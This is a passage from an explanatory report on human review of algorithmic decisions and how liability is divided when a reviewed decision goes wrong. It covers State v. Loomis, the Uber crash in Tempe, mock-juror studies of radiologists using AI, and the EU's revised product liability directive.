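In 2017 a federal magistrate judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check the scores that threatened their jobs. He dismissed their other constitutional claims. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but said the district would then have to base high-stakes decisions on something else. The district settled that year and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

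School officials took part in these dismissals, but their involvement did not settle the question. An official who cannot check a score is little better able than the teacher disputing it to find out whether it is wrong.

Human involvement defeated a challenge to the use of a risk score in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in a case connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk. The sentencing judge mentioned the rating and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was secret.

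The state supreme court upheld the sentence. The judge had independent reasons for it, including the facts of the offence, and was free to disregard the score. He had also said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Loomis could also check much of the information behind his score, which the Houston teachers could not do. The court added that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required any report that includes a score to carry written warnings about the program's limits.

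The judge had much of what the Cigna doctors allegedly lacked: a file, his own reasons, the power to decide differently and a public hearing at which Loomis's lawyer could speak. If those features are what make human involvement count, they explain the result.

The judge's assurance that the score made no difference is weaker evidence, since the résumé experiment suggests that a sincere reviewer can be wrong about what influenced her. The written warnings may not help much either, as a similar warning did little for clinicians reading chest X-rays. A better record would have included the sentence the judge planned to impose before he saw the score.

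### Preparing a review for a challenge

Across these cases, courts have looked at what the deployer promised, what its reviewers did, what happened to reviewers who disagreed, and whether reviewers could have reached a different result. How much each factor matters depends on the legal claim. A private insurer facing a contract claim should start with its promises, while a public employer also has to show that the affected person could check the evidence.

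Promises are the easiest to examine in advance. Suppose an insurer's refusal letters state that "a physician has reviewed your medical records", but its logs show that a physician opened the records in only 60 percent of refusals. The statement is untrue in four letters out of ten. The insurer should either have physicians open the records before every refusal or change the letter. The same check should cover policy documents, websites and what staff tell patients on the telephone.

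Incentives are harder to see because managers may set them without considering the review. A finance department may set a target for shorter stays to control costs, but a court may see it as an instruction to follow the software. To check for this pressure, an insurer could compare the performance ratings of reviewers who often override the system with those of reviewers who rarely do, adjusting for case difficulty. If frequent overriders get lower ratings even when later checks show they were right, reviewers have little practical freedom to use their formal authority to disagree.

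The hardest thing to prove is that a reviewer could have decided otherwise. Overrides that managers let stand are good evidence. If there are few overrides because the system is accurate, showing that reviewers catch errors planted to test them would also be good evidence. None of the rulings described here rested on such a test.

A deployer's lawyers might advise against testing reviewers with planted mistakes. If the reviewers missed most of them, the deployer might have to disclose the result to the other side, just as UnitedHealth had to disclose its staff reviews. But having little evidence about the reviewers' work is also risky, since Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not explain what its reviewers had contributed. A poor test result does the most damage when the deployer changes nothing, and much less if it can show that it cut caseloads the following month and tested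 the reviewers again.

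## Who is held responsible when a reviewed decision is wrong

When a court rules against a deployer, the deployer usually has to pay. The reviewer can also lose her job or licence, or face prosecution, and the provider may owe compensation if its software was faulty. How the law divides the blame also affects the review, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit will treat a program's advice differently from one whose hospital has promised to protect her.

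### How the law divides liability

Suppose a hospital buys software that checks brain scans for bleeding. The software wrongly marks a scan as normal, a radiologist confirms the result after a quick look, and the patient suffers brain damage. Four bodies of law usually bear on who is responsible, though the details vary by country.

Under negligence law, a person is liable if they failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the legal literature, traditional doctrine places liability for medical errors on clinicians. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review from Romania, says the responsible person is usually the one who could have anticipated and prevented the harm but did not. A reviewer's job is largely to anticipate and prevent the software's mistakes, so she is the obvious defendant.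 The hospital may also have been negligent if it never tested the software or gave her too many scans to read. The software provider may have been negligent too, but a patient would struggle to prove what went wrong inside its program.

Under employment law in England and the United States, an employer is generally liable for its staff's negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself, so the employer usually pays. It can still discipline or dismiss the radiologist. In 1957 the House of Lords let an employer recover damages from a lorry driver whose carelessness had cost it money, though British insurers later agreed not to use this right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. A radiologist who works as an independent contractor does not automatically get an employee's protection.

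Contract law determines how the hospital and the provider share the loss. The provider may cap what it will pay, or require a radiologist to check every output. If the hospital skips that check, it may lose its claim against the provider. Such terms can leave the customer with the whole loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes clients bear any losses that its AI agent causes.

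*Product liability* law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The patient must still show a defect, and one wrong output may not be enough, because a program that finds 95 percent of bleeds will miss some even when it works as advertised.

A patient can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the software maker over a wrong decision and still recover nothing, because the radiologist may have taken reasonable care, the hospital may have followed accepted practice, and the software may have met its specification.

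Removing the reviewer raises a different legal problem. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes a *New England Journal of Medicine* commentary on Doctronic's automated prescription renewals. Federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe certain drugs, and the commentary discusses whether renewals without one could break that law. A licensing board also cannot discipline software as it can a doctor, because software holds no licence.

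### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The French investigators described problems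 with the crew's response, their training and the feedback from the aircraft, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification standards, under which an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it hands over in an emergency and the pilot fails, the failure is officially the pilot's alone. A medical program sold on condition that a clinician checks every output could have the same effect, because any error that reached a patient would count as a failure of the check.

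The argument can apply even when the operator is partly at fault. Elish accepts that staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made its 1979 accident worse by shutting off pumps, but points out that their instruments were misleading and that managers had neglected maintenance. The article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though Elish expects those perceptions to influence courts and official inquiries.

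Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the public learned of the overdoses, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong.

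By this reasoning, an insurer's medical director is unlikely to be held responsible. Wrongful refusals come to light slowly, and the patients in the nH Predict and PxDx lawsuits are suing the companies, not the doctors who signed the refusals. A safety driver in a self-driving car is much more likely to be held responsible.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

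The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for a second, which Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not alert the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

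Vasquez looked down six seconds before the crash and kept looking down for about five. The NTSB found that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that the show was only playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

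An attentive driver could almost certainly have stopped. Vasquez was traveling at 44 miles an hour and had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from about 350 feet away. At the braking rate police estimated for that road, a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would have needed about 235 feet to stop.

The investigators also found many problems at Uber's self-driving division, which had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Managers seldom checked the videos of drivers unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It had trained drivers to watch for jaywalkers, whom they met routinely, but had not designed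 the software to account for them.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to the safety magazine ISHN.

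Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that in March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The court also ordered her to pay restitution, including to insurance companies, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, it was only a matter of time.

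The case does not fit Elish's theory neatly. Vasquez had more control than the Air France pilots, since she only had to watch the road and brake, and she was probably watching a television show instead. A second employee in the car might not have saved Herzberg, because that employee's task was to record events on a laptop, but a colleague's presence would have made it much harder for Vasquez to watch television.

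Blaming the driver did not protect the technology either. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and left Arizona, and other companies slowed their programmes. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so it bore some of the financial cost.

But the theory does describe the criminal case, in which the courts dealt only with Vasquez's part in the crash. She could have prevented this particular crash, but Uber's managers determined how likely such a crash was across the whole fleet. They assigned one person to watch a road for hours and brake in an emergency, then barely checked whether she was watching.

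### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Few lawsuits over medical AI reach a jury, so researchers have run experiments with mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 members of the public. Each read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI.

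In the brain bleed case, just over 56 percent of people sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. That share rose to nearly 75 percent if the AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed, and fell to 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection, and with roughly 260 people in each group, the drop from 56 to 50 percent could easily be chance.

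When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its "normal" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient over the radiologist from half to a third. Measuring its software's error rates may therefore also give a hospital evidence to defend its doctors.

A second experiment by the same research group, published in March 2026, varied when a radiologist read a scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that all 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. She read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Nearly 75 percent of participants found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read it once, compared with 53 percent when she read it twice. With so few participants, the true difference could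 plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

These results give radiologists a legal incentive to accept the software's flags. Suppose the software flags 100 scans on which a radiologist sees no bleed, and it is right about three of them. If she overrules all 100 flags, three patients come to harm, and if all three sued, she could expect to lose about two of the cases. If she accepts every flag, 97 patients have unnecessary follow-up, but hardly any of them would sue her. Accepting the flags may be best for patients, since a missed bleed can be far worse than another scan, but she has the same incentive when the follow-up does more harm than good. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

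Radiologists have a legal incentive to accept the software's alarms, but not to accept all of its results. A radiologist who sees a bleed on a scan the software marked normal has strong legal reasons to report it.

#### The same treatment, with and without AI support

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether the pattern holds in Germany, where juries do not decide and courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. The hospital's AI had recommended either the dose she received or the other one. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed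 that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | The other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated doctors about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the dose they gave, whichever dose it was. Doctors who departed from standard care against the AI's advice received the lowest ratings. When the AI recommended something unusual, doctors who accepted its advice and those who rejected it received statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups. The study repeated a 2021 American experiment and found much the same result, so the pattern does not seem to be a passing reaction to new technology.

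Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought the doctor's decision was reasonable. They judged the doctor less harshly than participants in the brain bleed experiments did, perhaps because choosing a dose seems more like a matter of judgment than overlooking a bleed does. None of the participants heard opposing experts or discussed the case with other jurors, and real malpractice claims usually settle. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction in which AI advice shifts blame than of how often a doctor would lose.

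### What overseers feel responsible for

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how overseers see their own role. In it, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. Some could choose from six actions. For the others, an AI system had blocked the options it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

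People with only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than those with a choice. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to it. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference, which suggests that people feel responsible as long as they have some real choice.

When overseers felt less responsible, the share of responsibility they assigned to the system's developer did not change significantly. The researchers did not ask about the overseer's employer, which in most regulated industries would be the company deploying the system.

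A reviewer whose screen offers only a "confirm" button is much like the participants who had only one action available. She may feel that the decision is not hers, while a patient or a juror sees her name on it. Nobody has yet measured both views of the same decision. An experiment could ask overseers how responsible they felt, then show mock jurors a recording of what each overseer saw and could do. If jurors blamed overseers with one available action as much as those with six, that would be stronger evidence of a moral crumple zone than a single court case.

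In the experiment, people also made better decisions when the AI left them one option than when it left several, because the options it left always included the correct action in the first nine emergencies. Participants were therefore most accurate when they contributed least to the decision, and Faas and colleagues question whether such designs should involve a human at all.

### Does personal responsibility make reviewers careful?

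The best argument for holding reviewers personally responsible is that only they know how hard they looked. A reviewer who loses nothing by missing an error has little personal incentive to examine the last difficult case of the day. Rachel Mitchell, the county attorney whose office prosecuted Vasquez, said that safety must be a driver's first priority whatever technology is available. If courts excused safety drivers because watching a road is boring, companies would have even less human protection against their software's mistakes.

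Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people in a simulated flight task were less likely to rely on automation uncritically when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability in that experiment was immediate and covered all of the participants' work.

A lawsuit is a different kind of accountability because it comes years later and only after serious harm. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care but their families could. It found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. If the threat of lawsuits had made doctors more careful in ways that helped patients, those who could not sue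 should have done worse.

The Tempe crash also shows that a severe penalty achieves little if nobody checks for violations. Uber could dismiss drivers for using a phone, and Arizona law forbade watching a screen at the wheel. But Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and had received a reward for her performance a few months earlier. Weekly checks of the cabin video would probably have done more to keep her eyes on the road than the remote threat of prosecution.

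Reviewers probably take more care when someone regularly checks their accuracy, whereas the fear of a rare lawsuit makes them defensive. An employer can run these checks by planting errors for reviewers to catch and having a second person review the same decisions, without making anyone personally liable for an honest mistake.

### Moving responsibility away from the reviewer

*Keeping responsibility with the firm* puts the cost on the organisation that chooses the software, sets the caseload and can buy insurance. In civil cases, employers' liability for their staff already puts much of the cost there. A firm could go further and promise in writing to pay its reviewers' legal costs and damages unless they acted recklessly. But a large firm may treat compensation as an ordinary expense and change nothing.

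British financial rules address that drawback by requiring firms to name a senior manager who answers for staffing and supervision. Under such a rule, a manager at Uber would have had to justify the move to one driver per car and the lack of video checks. However, a manager without the budget to fix such problems could also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Protecting reviewers who follow procedure would remove some of the pressure to accept every alarm. A hospital could adopt the double reading from the Penn State experiment and guarantee not to discipline radiologists who complete both readings and honestly disagree with the AI. The protection has to come from the employer, an insurer or a statute, because 53 percent of mock jurors still found against the radiologist who read the scan twice.

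The rule would have to cover actual review work, not just completed forms, or reviewers would learn to do only what the form requires. It would not have helped Vasquez, who broke the phone policy. It would protect a lender's clerk who confirms refusals because her screen shows nothing else, and it would hold the lender responsible for the design.

*Provider liability* gives the company that builds the software a reason to make it safer. The European Union is strengthening it through revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which cover products that first go on sale or into use in the EU from 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* made the start date one day earlier than in the original wording. The new rules treat software as a product. ActuIA explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for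 injuries caused by a defect, even if it was not at fault.

The directive also limits a provider's ability to avoid liability by blaming a reviewer. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the provider still owes the victim full compensation, although it may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. The provider cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract. It could still argue that its software was not defective, because it designed the product for use with a radiologist's check and said so. How courts respond to that argument will largely determine whether the directive shifts blame away from reviewers.

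Product Law Perspective (2026) reports that software already on the market stays under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings it under the new ones. A hospital may therefore have two versions of one program under different rules, and should record which version it used for each patient. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss. It could therefore help a patient whose brain bleed the software missed, but not an applicant whom a lender or employer wrongly refused.

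Applicants in that position still have to rely on data protection, discrimination or contract law, or prove that someone was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview by Jahangir (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for new rules. The Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.
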